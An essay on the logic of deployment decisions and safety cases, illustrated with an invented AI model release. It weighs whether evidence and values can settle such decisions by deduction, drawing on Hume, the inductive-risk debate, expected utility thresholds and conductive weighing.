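# Do deployment decisions follow from evidence and values? The logic of safety cases

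## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

A deployment decision is the choice to put a system into use, restrict it, delay it or withhold it. When the system is hazardous, as a nuclear reactor, an airliner or a powerful AI model can be, the people deciding have evidence about what it does and views about what matters, such as how much risk anyone may impose on strangers. Philosophers, engineers and regulators have long disagreed about how to get from evidence and values to a decision. Some hold that the decision follows by deduction once somebody has written down the evidence, the values and a rule that connects them. Others hold that no such rule is adequate and that the decision-maker has to weigh, which means comparing the strength of the reasons for and against and reaching a verdict that no rule fixed in advance.

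The dispute has a practical form in several industries because developers there must produce a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an argument, organised step by step and backed by evidence, for the claim that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Deciding what is "safe enough" requires an acceptability criterion, a stated condition under which the remaining risk counts as acceptable. One example is a maximum yearly probability of a disaster of a given size.

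### An invented release decision

Imagine a developer that has just finished training a general-purpose AI model. It can release the model to anyone with an account, restrict it to vetted customers, or withhold it while engineers do more work. Its staff worry that the model might help someone make a biological weapon. Hired testers make 1,000 attempts to get such help past the model's safeguards, and none succeeds. The developer's analysts combine this result with estimates of how many people would try after release and how many of those could act on what they learned. They conclude that release would carry a yearly chance of less than one in ten million of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. (The figure comes from a sketch that Buhl and colleagues offer purely as an illustration. It is not an agreed standard.)

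The developer's board could set out its decision like this:

- **Finding:** releasing this model would carry a yearly chance of less than one in ten million of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths.
- **Value principle:** no developer may impose on the public a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of such an event.
- **Decision rule:** a developer may release any model whose release keeps within that limit.
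- **Conclusion:** the developer may release this model.

The argument needs a decision rule because the value principle only prohibits releases above the ceiling and leaves open whether releases below it are allowed. A director could accept both the finding and the principle and still reject the conclusion without contradicting herself, perhaps because the model also leaks users' private messages. The decision rule supplies the missing step by allowing releases within the limit. It is easy to leave out because the argument sounds complete without it, but anyone who argues "we are under the limit, so we can go ahead" relies on a rule of this kind, even if it is unstated.

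### Valid, sound and inductive arguments

With the rule in place, the board's argument is valid. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines an argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. Validity concerns only the connection between premises and conclusion, so a valid argument can be absurd: all toasters are made of gold, all golden things are time-travel devices, so all toasters are time-travel devices. A sound argument is valid and has true premises.

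The board's argument is sound only if the analysts estimated the risk correctly, one in ten million is the right ceiling, and staying under that ceiling is enough for permission. The testers' work bears only on the risk estimate. If the analysts made an arithmetical error, the argument is unsound, but the model may still be harmless, because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. The board would lose its reason for release but would have no new evidence of danger. In practice, Buhl and colleagues would have the board treat the model as unsafe, since they assume that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly otherwise. That presumption is a further rule about what to do that doesn't follow from logic.

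The finding has a different kind of support. The step from test results to finding is inductive, meaning that its premises make the conclusion credible without guaranteeing it. Even if all 1,000 attempts failed and the analysts reasoned carefully, the risk may still be above the ceiling, because an attacker could find a trick that no tester thought of. *The role of causal criteria in causal inferences*, a paper on how epidemiologists infer causes from statistical associations, likewise distinguishes strong inductive inferences, in which a false conclusion is improbable given the premises, from valid deductions, in which it is impossible.

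So the board's deduction rests on an induction, as deductions about the world normally do. *Cognitive success*, a defence of using different systems of reasoning for different purposes, argues that deduction is of almost no use on empirical matters to someone who cannot also reason inductively, because such deductions usually need a general premise that only induction can confirm. Since evidence does not deliver certainty, people who ask whether deployment decisions can follow from evidence and values can only sensibly be asking about the last step. They are asking whether the verdict follows from the values and the findings, when the findings are held with whatever confidence the evidence warrants.

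### Why facts alone do not settle it

However good the test results are, the board still needs the value principle and the decision rule. The classic argument for this comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he remarked that writers on morality reason for a while about what is and is not the case, then slip without notice into statements about what ought and ought not to be. It seemed to him "altogether inconceivable" that the second kind of statement could be deduced from the first.

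Pigden (2011), in *Hume on Is and Ought*, reads this as a point of logic. Logicians of Hume's time assumed that the content of a valid argument's conclusion must already be present in its premises, so an "ought" can't appear in the conclusion if it appears nowhere in the premises. The logician Arthur Prior supplied a correction to this principle. From "no tester succeeded" it follows validly that "either no tester succeeded or the developer ought to release the model", but the inference is still valid if we replace "ought to release" with "ought to destroy". The board's case needs only the corrected principle, which is that an "ought" follows from facts by logic alone only when it can be replaced in this way without affecting validity.

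Scholars still disagree about what Hume meant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, the dominant twentieth-century reading took the passage as a general ban on inferring evaluations from facts, but some interpreters think he was attacking only strict demonstration in ethics and left room for probable arguments with moral conclusions. The logical point does not depend on which reading is right. It also does not make values a matter of mere feeling. Pigden insists that the gap between "is" and "ought" is compatible with moral truths, even ones that hold because of natural facts.

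He also describes a way to cross the gap using definitions, which safety engineers will recognise. "Fritz is a bachelor" does not entail "Fritz has no wife" by logical form alone, but it does once someone adds the definition of "bachelor". A developer could likewise write into its policy that "acceptable risk" means a yearly chance below one in ten million. The claim that the model's risk is acceptable then follows from the finding by definition. But the value judgement is now in the definition, where readers are less likely to notice it, and somebody still has to defend it.

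*From epistemology to policy* (Young 2022) argues that policy recommendations depend on values even when the evidence is complete, using thought experiments that remove scientific uncertainty. In one of them, policymakers want to eradicate a disease, and scientists establish beyond doubt that compulsory vaccination is the only means. It still does not follow that vaccination should be compulsory, because the policymakers could give up the goal instead. To recommend compulsion is to hold that it is acceptable, in the circumstances, to override people's right to refuse medical treatment.

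Real documents often leave such premises out. Young describes the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette's analysis of the Rasmussen Report, a 1975 American report on reactor safety. She found three arguments in it for accepting the risks of nuclear power, whose only stated premises were estimates of the size of those risks. To reach the conclusion, she had to add that people should accept any risk of low probability, that any risk smaller than those society already accepts is morally acceptable, or that the estimated risks are insignificant beside the expected economic benefits. Each of these added premises is disputable, and Shrader-Frechette herself objected that they do not account for how fairly the risks are distributed or what later generations will bear.

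### The premise that anyone can add

A gap of this kind is easy to fill, because any argument becomes valid once someone adds the sentence "if these premises hold, so does the conclusion". Govier, in *The Problem of Missing Premises*, calls the added sentence the associated conditional. In the invented case it would be "if these findings hold, release". A board that preferred to keep the model back could add "if these findings hold, withhold" and have an equally valid argument. So the fact that someone can present a decision as a deduction is no evidence that the decision is right, or even that anyone reached it by deduction.

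Govier argues against deductivism, the view that all good arguments are deductively valid and that a critic should therefore add premises to an argument until it is valid. One attraction of this view, which she quotes from a textbook by Stephen Thomas, is that it moves all doubt about the reasoning into the premises, where people can inspect it. She replies that the associated conditional gives them nothing new to inspect. Anyone who can judge whether "if these findings hold, release" is true could have judged the original argument directly.

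A more general premise gives critics more to test. Govier's example is an argument by Garrett Hardin, who suggested that since it would not shock anyone to sterilise a woman after her twentieth child, the number could be lowered until population growth was under control. The associated conditional merely repeats this argument. A more general premise would be "whenever something is permissible in an extreme case, it is permissible in a less extreme but socially significant one", which critics can try on other cases, where it does badly. But Govier cautions that Hardin may never have believed anything so sweeping, and that it is perhaps unfair to attribute it to him. The same doubt applies to Shrader-Frechette's reconstruction of the reactor report. The doubt is much weaker when a board is about to expose other people to a risk, because those people can ask the board to state its own rule.

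Hitchcock (2011), in *Inference Claims*, offers a test for whether the board's rule does more than repeat its verdict. One example is the argument that Napoleon ruled France and was exiled to Elba, so he was short. Hitchcock says a true generalisation backs it up, since every ruler of France exiled to Elba was short. But because Napoleon was the only such ruler, nobody could know the generalisation without first knowing his height. It also fails for imaginary cases, since Jacques Chirac would not have been short if he had been exiled to Elba. Hitchcock concludes that the generalisation behind an argument must hold for hypothetical as well as actual cases, and that people must be able to know it without already knowing the conclusion. *Cognitive success* similarly requires general premises about matters of fact to be supported by a sample that excludes the case in question.

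The same test applies to a decision rule, even though a rule is not a matter of fact and nobody can confirm it by sampling. "A developer may release any model that our testers examined this spring" covers one model, and the only reason to accept it is the verdict on that model. The rule about the one-in-ten-million ceiling also has consequences for other models, including a competitor's model with the same findings, an older model that the developer kept back, and a future model that is just over the ceiling. The directors can ask whether they would accept those consequences. If they would object to a competitor releasing a model on the same findings, they do not really hold the rule.

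More precisely, the question about deployment decisions is whether people can state and defend the decision rule before they judge the case, or whether the rule only restates a verdict they have already reached in some other way. If it only restates the verdict, they decided by weighing the considerations and wrote the deduction afterwards. The timing of the rule is good evidence but not conclusive, since a board can announce an arbitrary rule months ahead, and a rule that somebody formulates late may have a defence that does not depend on the case.

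When Hitchcock randomly sampled arguments from library books and phone-in programmes, fewer than one in ten were formally valid or even candidates for formal validity, though plenty of the rest were presumably good. Requiring explicit rules may therefore seem too strict. On Hitchcock's account, the general rule behind an argument can be unstated, and it can carry a qualification such as "probably" or "presumably". But a board whose rule is "presumably, a developer may release a model that keeps within the limit" still has to decide, without help from the rule, whether this model is an exception.

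### Acceptable, permitted, best

"The risk is acceptable", "release is permitted" and "release is the best option" are different conclusions that need different premises. People can easily lose track of which one an argument has established, even when everyone accepts the rule it uses.

To call the risk acceptable is to make a claim about the model in a particular setting, measured against a criterion. Permission concerns an act, and an act can violate requirements unrelated to the size of the risk. Suppose the developer had promised a government agency thirty days with the model before release and gave it none. The release would be wrong even though the chance of a catastrophe had not changed. The decision rule in the board's argument omits such requirements because it treats meeting the risk ceiling as enough for permission. A more careful rule would include them, and the board would then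 need findings on each one.

Calling release the best option means comparing it with the alternatives. If restricting the model to vetted customers would bring most of the benefit at a tenth of the risk, full release may be acceptable and permitted but still a poor choice. Conversely, if every option, including withholding the model, leaves the public's risk above the ceiling, even the best option is unacceptable by the stated criterion. Moral philosophers disagree about whether the best act is always permitted. Those who judge acts only by their outcomes think it is, while those who think people have a right not to be exposed to certain risks without their consent think it isn't.

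Young gives the example of an expert panel advising on a new pesticide, with the sole aim of reducing harm to people. The panel knows for certain that the new compound causes less cancer than existing pesticides, damages the environment less and costs less. This does not settle whether to approve it, because the panel has compared it only with other pesticides, and banning them all and moving to organic farming might reduce harm further. Shrader-Frechette saw the same problem in an assessment for the US Environmental Protection Agency, where her colleagues set out to find the best way to meet a river basin's energy demand and treated coal and nuclear fission as the only options worth assessing. In her view, they made an ethical judgement when they drew up that list, though they would not have said so. A developer that compares its model only with those already on the market does the same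 thing, because it leaves out delay and restriction. Once the list is complete, the options still need to be ranked, by expected loss (the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability) or by some other method.

According to Buhl and colleagues, a safety case argues for the first of these conclusions. They use "the system is safe enough" interchangeably with "the system does not pose unacceptable risk", and they leave the deployment decision to others, such as company leadership or a regulator. The safety criterion may involve a comparison. For example, the makers of a self-driving car may try to show that it is at least as safe as a human driver, but the human driver is a benchmark, not one of the options the board is choosing between. The directors in the invented case could therefore have a flawless safety case for full release and still be right to release the system only to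 the vetted customers.

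## Evidence, error costs and expected utility, from 1953

In the invented release decision, the analysts supply the finding and the directors supply the value principle and the decision rule. That division of labour works only if the analysts can reach their finding without making value judgements. Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that they can't. If he was right, the directors apply their values to a finding that already depends on the analysts' values.

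Philosophers now call Rudner's target the value-free ideal. Schurz, in *Hypothetical value judgements*, defends a version on which the justification of scientific knowledge should not depend on wealth, power, prestige or any other value besides the pursuit of knowledge. Scientists may still let such values guide what they study, and other people may use the results for their own purposes. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, separates two claims that the ideal usually combines. The descriptive claim is that scientists can, at least in principle, keep these values out of their scientific choices. The normative claim is that they should do so as far as possible. An argument can refute one claim without refuting the other, since scientists might be able to exclude these values and still have good reason not to.

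### Rudner's argument

Rudner was dissatisfied with earlier critics of the ideal. They had pointed out that people need values to decide whether to do science at all and which problems to study, and that scientists are human and have biases. Defenders could answer that such judgements either come before the scientific work or contaminate it. Rudner wanted an argument that would apply even to a perfect scientist who followed the correct method. It runs as follows:

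1. Scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
4. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgements.

His examples come from quality control. We would want to be very sure before accepting that a drug contains no lethal quantity of a toxic ingredient, but we would settle for less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone there had consciously put the question that way.

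Statisticians make a choice of this kind whenever they set a significance level. A researcher who tests for an effect at the 5% level accepts a one-in-twenty risk of declaring an effect where there is none. Rudner quotes a textbook's statement that the customary levels have no rigid theoretical justification. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk", and Rudner's reasoning became known as the argument from inductive risk.

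In the invented case, the analysts assert that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below one in ten million. On Rudner's view, they must already have decided that their tests and estimates are good enough to assert this, and that decision reflects how serious they think a mistake would be. The board's deduction is still valid, but values enter through the analysts' assertion as well as through the value principle. Rudner did not conclude that scientists should give up on objectivity, which he thought lay at least partly in being precise about which value judgements an inquiry involves.

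### Jeffrey's reply: report the probability

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected the first step. He held that a scientist's proper job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses, and that others then decide what to do.

He argued for this using the example of a batch of polio vaccine. Testing a sample gives a definite probability that the whole batch is free from active virus. A physician who wants to inoculate children needs that probability to be higher than a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys does, but the hypothesis is the same in both cases. A scientist who accepts or rejects it once and for all therefore can't meet both needs. Always applying the strictest standard would be too strict for every less serious use. If the scientist reports the probability instead, the physician and the vet can each use it to make their own decision. Testers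 who certify an AI model simply as "safe" create the same problem, because giving access to a hundred vetted researchers may require less assurance than giving it to the general public.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis has probability p thereby accepts another hypothesis, that the probability is p. Jeffrey answered that it is no more a scientist's job to accept hypotheses about probabilities than to accept any others. He still counted the objection among the weightiest difficulties for his own view. The others were the lack of a satisfactory theory of probability and the fact that physics textbooks state Maxwell's equations without giving a degree of confirmation. He conceded that these difficulties might defeat his view, but denied that they could save Rudner's.

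Later critics, including the philosopher Heather Douglas, developed Rudner's point into a charge of infinite regress, in which each probability needs a further probability for its own reliability. Schurz replies that the regress soon stops mattering. If analysts are 95% sure that the risk of error lies between 4% and 6%, a decision-maker can use the expected value of 5% or the two limits, and another layer of uncertainty would make no practical difference. This answers the charge, but the choice between the expected value and the limits can itself change a decision.

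### Levi's defence of scientific standards

Isaac Levi disagreed with both Rudner and Jeffrey. In *Must the scientist make value judgements?* (1984), first published in 1960, he argued that scientists do accept hypotheses and can do so without letting their own preferences influence the result.

Audi (1982), in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, sets out how Levi defended this. Levi separated accepting a hypothesis from acting on it, since a person can accept something without any practical aim. He granted that acceptance requires a minimum probability, but denied that the investigator's values have to set it. In his view, a scientist committed to the canons of scientific inference need make no further value judgement. Levi left open whether those canons fix the same minimum for everyone. This is a considerable gap, because if two careful scientists may choose different minimums,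 Rudner can ask what guides the choice.

Audi thinks that purely scientific reasons could guide the decision to accept a hypothesis. A scientist might decide, before looking at any particular case, never to accept a hypothesis with a probability below 0.99. She could then accept that a drug is not toxic and still oppose putting it into general use, because whether to use it widely depends on what is at stake for patients.

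Fixed minimums have a problem of their own, which Audi illustrates with a fair lottery of 1,000 tickets. Someone who accepts every claim with a probability of at least 0.999 must accept, for each ticket, that it will lose, while also believing that one will win. Similarly, a developer that ruled out 1,000 independent hazards, each with a 0.999 probability of being absent, would face a 63% chance that at least one was present.

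The disagreement between Levi and Jeffrey has limited bearing on a deployment decision. Even if scientists can, as Levi holds, accept "this model is safe" on purely scientific grounds, that does not justify releasing it. The directors still need to know how likely the model is to be unsafe and what would happen if it were.

### Deriving a release threshold

Expected utility theory combines those two inputs. A utility is a number that represents how good or bad an outcome is. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Jeffrey calls the rule "choose the act with the greatest expectation" the Bayes criterion. In his example, a person is deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake. She thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and she would enjoy skating as much as she would dislike a soaking. Weighted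 by those odds, skating scores 4 − 1 = 3 and staying on the bank scores 0, so she should skate.

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the rule a deeper defence in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility for some set of probabilities and utilities. One condition is that a person who prefers A to B and B to C must not prefer C to A. The theorem does not specify which utilities a person should have, so a board that cares little about other people's deaths can satisfy all of Savage's conditions.

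For the release decision, let p be the probability that the system is unsafe. Releasing a safe system brings a benefit B, releasing an unsafe one causes a harm C, and withholding the system counts as zero. The expected utility of release is (1 − p)B − pC. The rule permits release when this is at least zero:

- pC ≤ (1 − p)B
- pC + pB ≤ B
- p ≤ B / (B + C)

If B is 10 and C is 5,000, the threshold is 10/5,010, or about 0.2%. Only the ratio of harm to benefit matters, so B = 1 and C = 500 would give the same answer. Dressel's more general formula also covers cases in which withholding has good or bad effects of its own. With those effects set to zero, it requires a probability of at least C/(B + C), here about 99.8%, that the system is safe.

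Once the directors have p, B, C and the rule, the verdict follows by arithmetic. Jeffrey notes that anyone who accepts the Bayes criterion can criticise a decision that conforms to it only by criticising the probabilities or utilities. The rule also constrains the directors, who can fix B and C before the testers start work and must then apply the same threshold to any other system with the same stakes.

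But suppose the analysts can only narrow p to between 0.1% and 0.3%. At 0.1%, the expected utility of release is 9.99 − 5 = 4.99, so the directors may release. At 0.3%, it is 9.97 − 15 = −5.03, so they should withhold. The evidence therefore doesn't settle the decision, even though it puts the risk within a narrow range.

### What the calculation takes for granted

There may be no good reason to choose any particular probability, though insisting on a single one would avoid the problem. Jeffrey reported in 1956 that the most influential statisticians of the day thought scientists often have no reasonable grounds for assigning probabilities to hypotheses at all. Dressel cites the philosopher Wendy Parker's remark that one must know a lot to be justified in saying 0.38 rather than 0.37 or 0.39. Test scores for AI models raise a related difficulty. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) argue in *The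 Benchmarking Epistemology* that a benchmark score measures performance on a particular dataset and problem, and that any wider conclusion needs further assumptions with evidence of their own. An estimate of how a model will behave after release is one such conclusion.

The directors could use the midpoint of the range, 0.2%. The expected utility of release is then 9.98 − 10 = −0.02, so they should withhold, but raising B from 10 to 10.1 would favor release. They could also compare only the worst outcomes, in the spirit of the minimax rule that the statistician Abraham Wald proposed for cases without known prior probabilities. The worst result of release is a harm of 5,000 and the worst result of withholding is a lost benefit of 10, so they should withhold even if p were one in a billion. Jeffrey thought minimax was far too cautious as a general policy. He conceded that it may sometimes be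 wise, but said that nobody had explained when.

Either rule would restore the deduction. But the evidence gives the directors no reason to prefer one rule to the other, and if they pick whichever gives the answer they already favour, the deduction adds nothing to their judgement.

A single utility scale is just as large an assumption. B might stand for faster medical research and saved office time, and C for deaths, so someone has to decide how much of one equals a unit of the other. Some philosophers deny that such different reasons share a scale. Even if a common scale exists, the result depends heavily on the conversion. If C is 2,000, the threshold rises to about 0.5% and the directors may release on any estimate in the analysts' range. If C is 20,000, it falls to 0.05% and they should withhold on every estimate in that range. Two directors who accept the same evidence and the same rule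 can therefore reach opposite conclusions because they value the harm differently.

The calculation also compares only full release and withholding. Suppose the developer could restrict the model to vetted customers, which would keep 8 of the 10 units of benefit and cut the harm from an unsafe model to 500. The expected utility of restriction is then about 7.5 if p is 0.1% and 6.5 if p is 0.3%. Restriction beats both other options across this range, so the directors no longer need a more precise probability. Their stalemate was partly due to the evidence, but also to leaving out this option. Full release would be better only if p were below about 0.04%.

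### Value judgements inside the probability

Jeffrey's division of labour assumes that scientists can produce the probability without value judgements. Douglas challenged this in 2000 by looking at choices that scientists make long before they accept or reject a hypothesis. In *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, Henschen goes through Douglas's main example, experiments on whether dioxins cause liver cancer in rats. Researchers have to choose a significance level, and pathologists have to decide whether doubtful tissue samples are cancerous. Someone then has to decide whether the results show that small doses are harmless or that the risk rises steadily from zero. Depending on their direction, mistakes can lead to needless regulation of industry or expose the public to a poison.

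Schurz gives figures for a trial of this kind, with 100 rats in each group. Cancer appears in 25% of the exposed rats and 15% of the others, and a gap of about nine percentage points is significant at the 5% level. If five of the 25 cancers in the exposed group were borderline and the pathologists counted them as harmless, the gap would shrink to five points and the result would no longer be significant. In the invented release decision, the report that none of 1,000 attempts succeeded likewise depends on how the testers classified vague answers that might have helped an attacker a little.

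Henschen and Schurz both reply that these separate risks add up to the overall risk that the final hypothesis is false, and that this is the only risk a decision-maker needs to know. Where scientists can't estimate it precisely, Henschen suggests that they calculate limits by counting all the borderline cases as cancers and then counting none. This seems a good answer to Douglas on the descriptive claim, since scientists can report the limits without favouring either industry or the public. But it also widens the range, which makes it more likely to straddle the threshold. Schurz adds that better statistical methods can settle how to interpret the effects of small doses. That is less convincing, because at very low doses there may be too few cancers to tell the competing curves apart.

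The philosopher Gregor Betz defended the value-free ideal along similar lines in 2013. He argued that scientists can hedge their claims, for instance by giving ranges, until what remains is practically certain. They then run no significant inductive risk and need no value judgement to manage it. Betz's reasons were also political. As Dressel reports it, he thought that people who depend on science to make their own choices would lose some of their autonomy if moral assumptions had shaped the findings. A hedged claim of the sort Betz has in mind, such as "p lies between 0.1% and 0.3%", leaves the directors free to decide but gives them less precise information.

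Dressel (2022) tests both claims on an imaginary perfect scientist who puts the advancement of science first. When she chooses between two methods, she can give full weight to their scientific benefits and none to their effects on the public, so inductive risk does not refute the descriptive claim. The normative claim fails when two methods are equally good for science and one would be better for the public. She should then choose that one, since ignoring the public would give up a benefit without helping science. Dressel thinks such ties are fairly common, particularly in young fields and where probabilities are given as ranges.

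Scientists often have to give advice, and Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012) revives Rudner's conclusion for those who do. Steele generalises Rudner's assumption about how scientists must report their results, so that the argument covers more than accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. For example, if an official form offers only "low", "medium" and "high" risk, an adviser whose estimate falls between two categories has to choose one, and it is hard to see how she could do so without considering which mistake would be worse. The argument supports the descriptive claim as it applies to advisers, but it does not show that scientists need such values to form their own beliefs.

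Schurz answers that advisers should make conditional recommendations and leave the values to their audience. His example is L'Aquila, Italy, where an earthquake killed more than 300 people in April 2009. In 2012 a court sentenced six earthquake experts and an official to prison for giving an all-clear. The experts said that they had only described recent tremors as within the normal range. They were acquitted in 2014, but the official, who had passed the all-clear to the media, was not. Schurz thinks that experts should never give a categorical all-clear. If the chance of an earthquake is 5%, they should tell residents to leave if the residents judge the possible harm from staying to be more than 20 times the burden of leaving. A mother with children and a farmer with livestock may then reasonably decide differently.

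Analysts could advise the board in the same way. If p is between 0.1% and 0.3%, they would advise releasing the system if the harm from an unsafe one would be less than about 332 times the benefit from a safe one, and withholding it if the harm would be more than 999 times the benefit. Between those figures, the evidence is not precise enough to decide. This advice would satisfy Schurz's version of the value-free ideal, but it would not let each person act on their own values, as households in an earthquake zone can. The board has to choose one ratio for everyone the release puts at risk, including people who would choose 2,000.

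## The case for weighing, from 1971

A director who uses the expected utility formula has to express deaths and faster medical research in the same units. People make many practical decisions without a common unit, by considering the reasons on each side and judging which side is stronger. In *Challenge and Response* (1971), the American philosopher Carl Wellman called this way of reasoning conduction, to distinguish it from deduction and induction.

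### Wellman's conductive argument

Xie (2020) quotes Wellman's definition of a conductive argument in *The Notion of On-balance Premise Reconsidered*. Such an argument draws a conclusion about an individual case from premises about that case, without appealing to other cases. The premises support the conclusion but don't guarantee it. The board's reasoning in the invented release decision doesn't meet the condition about other cases, because its rule about the one-in-ten-million ceiling covers every model.

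The simplest conductive arguments give a single reason. *Conductive Argument* reproduces one of Wellman's examples, "You ought to help him because he has been very kind to you." Others give several reasons, and some also admit reasons against the conclusion. Wellman imagines a father who ought to take his son to the cinema, although his lawn needs cutting, because the film is ideal for children and will be gone by tomorrow. Each reason bears on the conclusion independently, since the lawn would still need cutting if the film were dull. A director might similarly argue that the developer ought to release its model because the model would speed up medical research and save office time, although it might also help someone make a weapon.

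Wellman thought weighing was a good model for this reasoning if not taken too literally. He rejected the idea of putting each reason on a scale, noting its weight and subtracting one total from the other. He compared the process to lifting a pile of pebbles in each hand and feeling which is heavier. This requires no units and leaves room for individual judgement. Govier, who developed Wellman's idea, also held that we cannot literally measure the reasons on each side and subtract, as *Wellman And Govier On Weighing Considerations In Conductive Pro And Contra Arguments* (2010) reports.

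But this gives a dissenter very little basis for an objection. If two directors consider the same reasons and disagree about which side weighs more, neither can point to the step where the other went wrong. Possin (2016) complains that decades of debate have made the nature of conductive arguments less and less clear.

The British philosopher W. D. Ross had described moral conflict in a similar way in *The Right and the Good* (1930). He listed several "prima facie duties", such as keeping promises, showing gratitude and not harming others, each of which is binding unless a weightier duty conflicts with it. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose may break it to help accident victims, but the promise still counts for something, and she ought to make it up to the friend afterwards. Ross thought we can be certain that promises matter, but that our verdict in a particular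 case is never more than a probable opinion. He accepted value principles but gave no general ranking for conflicts between them, and he doubted that anyone could supply a decision rule.

### Proposals, and good reasons on both sides

Kock (2007), in *Dialectical Obligations in Political Debate*, goes further and claims that arguments for proposals are never valid in the logician's sense. One of his reasons is that a proposal, such as invading a country or releasing a model, is neither true nor false. An argument is valid only if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, so a proposal can't be the conclusion of a valid argument.

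The board can avoid this objection because its conclusion, "the developer may release this model", is a statement about permission, and people can assert, deny and reason from such statements. Kock (2007), in *Is Practical Reasoning Presumptive?*, answers a similar move by arguing that we can't infer an act even from the judgement that it would be prudent, because duty or honour may override prudence. He is right that directors who accept "we may release" still have to choose whether to do so. But people outside the company mainly want to know whether the release is permissible, and an argument for that conclusion can be valid.

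His other ground is that the reasons on the losing side remain good reasons. *For Deliberative Disagreement* (Kock, 2023) contrasts a medical diagnosis with the choice of a meal. A doctor who sees a young woman with nausea has some reason to think she is pregnant. If gastritis turns out to be the cause, the nausea no longer counts as a sign of pregnancy. But when a diner chooses the lamb over the cheaper chicken, the chicken's price is still as good a reason for ordering it as it was before. Likewise, if the board withholds its model, patients still lose the faster research.

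Kock uses this point against the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton, who treated a good reason for an action as enough to support it until an opponent raises a suitable critical question, such as whether the action has bad side effects. Kock compares this to a switch that is either on or off. Almost every proposal has some drawback, so critical questions would switch off almost every argument for a proposal, along with the absurd ones. He also thinks the model encourages political debaters in the bad habit of refusing to admit that their opponents have any good arguments, because they assume that admitting one would concede the whole case.

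A decision could still be a deduction. The expected utility rule also leaves the losing reasons in place, since the possible harm remains in the sum even when the benefit exceeds it. Kock's examples do rule out a pair of exceptionless rules such as "release any model that would speed up medical research" and "withhold any model that might help someone make a weapon". A developer whose model fit both rules would have to both release and withhold it. Anyone who wants to deduce the decision has to give up or qualify at least one of these rules.

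### Deductive reconstruction

Brun and Betz (2016), in *Analysing practical argumentation*, develop a method for addressing this problem. They rewrite each practical argument as a valid deduction by adding a decision principle, a general premise about when an act is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. One of their examples is a debate about nuclear power from a debater's handbook, though they warn that many of its factual claims are false. The argument for nuclear power is that the world must meet its growing need for power, neither fossil fuels nor alternative sources can do so, and therefore the world should use more nuclear power. The argument against it is that nobody should implement a measure that poses severe environmental and health risks to present and future generations, expanding nuclear power would pose such risks, and therefore the world should not expand it.

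Both arguments are valid but their conclusions contradict each other, so nobody can consistently accept all of their premises. Even people who agree on every fact must reject a value premise, such as the claim that the world must meet its power needs whatever the risk, or that severe risks always rule a measure out. Brun and Betz think the proper way to balance conflicting reasons is to check positions for consistency like this rather than to count arguments, because a single argument on one side may override a dozen on the other. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, gives a similar example from the geoengineering debate, where it may be impossible to accept the precautionary principle, sustainability goals and a general ban on risky technologies together.

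The method shows a director that she must give something up, but not what to give up. Brun and Betz say that mapping the arguments provides no algorithm for weighing, but they offer some guidance on which principles are weaker. In their view, if a goal ought to be achieved and won't be unless the developer acts, it follows from the meaning of the words that the developer ought to act. If the goal *might* not be achieved otherwise, the principle is far less plausible, and people should be more willing to abandon it when principles conflict. A director who wants to release the model because medical research might be slower without it is relying on this weaker version.

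Reconstructing an argument deductively therefore moves the weighing from its end to the choice of premises. If a director rejects a principle to release a model, her colleagues can ask whether she would treat other models the same way, as they could with any decision rule.

### The on-balance premise

Another way to complete the argument is to leave both sets of reasons as they are and add a premise that compares them. Hansen (2011), whose account Xie discusses, calls this the on-balance premise. It states that the reasons for the conclusion, taken together, outweigh the reasons against it, taken together. Without it, Hansen says, the arguer has only indicated two sets of reasons that support opposite conclusions. The board's version might look like this:

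- Release would speed up medical research and save office time.
- Release might help someone make a weapon.
- The reasons for release outweigh the reasons against it.
- A developer may do whatever the stronger reasons favour.
- So the developer may release this model.

The fourth line, which is not part of Hansen's pattern, makes the argument valid. The conclusion follows from the third and fourth lines alone. The facts about research and weapons matter only because they are the directors' reasons for accepting the third line.

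If the directors reached the third line by judging which side had the stronger reasons, it only records the result of that weighing. Like the associated conditional that Govier criticised, it gives a critic nothing to assess besides the original judgement. But the directors might have calculated that the expected utility of release was 4.99, compared with zero for withholding. The third line would then be the conclusion of an earlier deduction, and a critic could check each input. The wording is the same either way, so a reader needs to know how the directors reached it. Even a line that only records their judgement has some use, because it makes it harder for them to claim later that the evidence alone forced their decision.

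Xie doubts that "outweighing" describes every kind of reason against a conclusion. Suppose the boy in Wellman's example doesn't like popular children's films. His dislike weakens the link between the film's being ideal for children and the conclusion that the parent should take him. It isn't itself a reason to stay at home, so it makes no sense to ask whether it is heavier than the film's merits. Similarly, if the hired testers in the release decision were less skilled than a real attacker, their 1,000 failed attempts would give less support to the finding. If the directors list this as a reason against release, with medical research as a reason for it, they will misjudge its importance. They should ask the analysts for a new risk estimate. Brun and Betz similarly object that lists of pros and cons suggest that every item bears on the final question in the same way.

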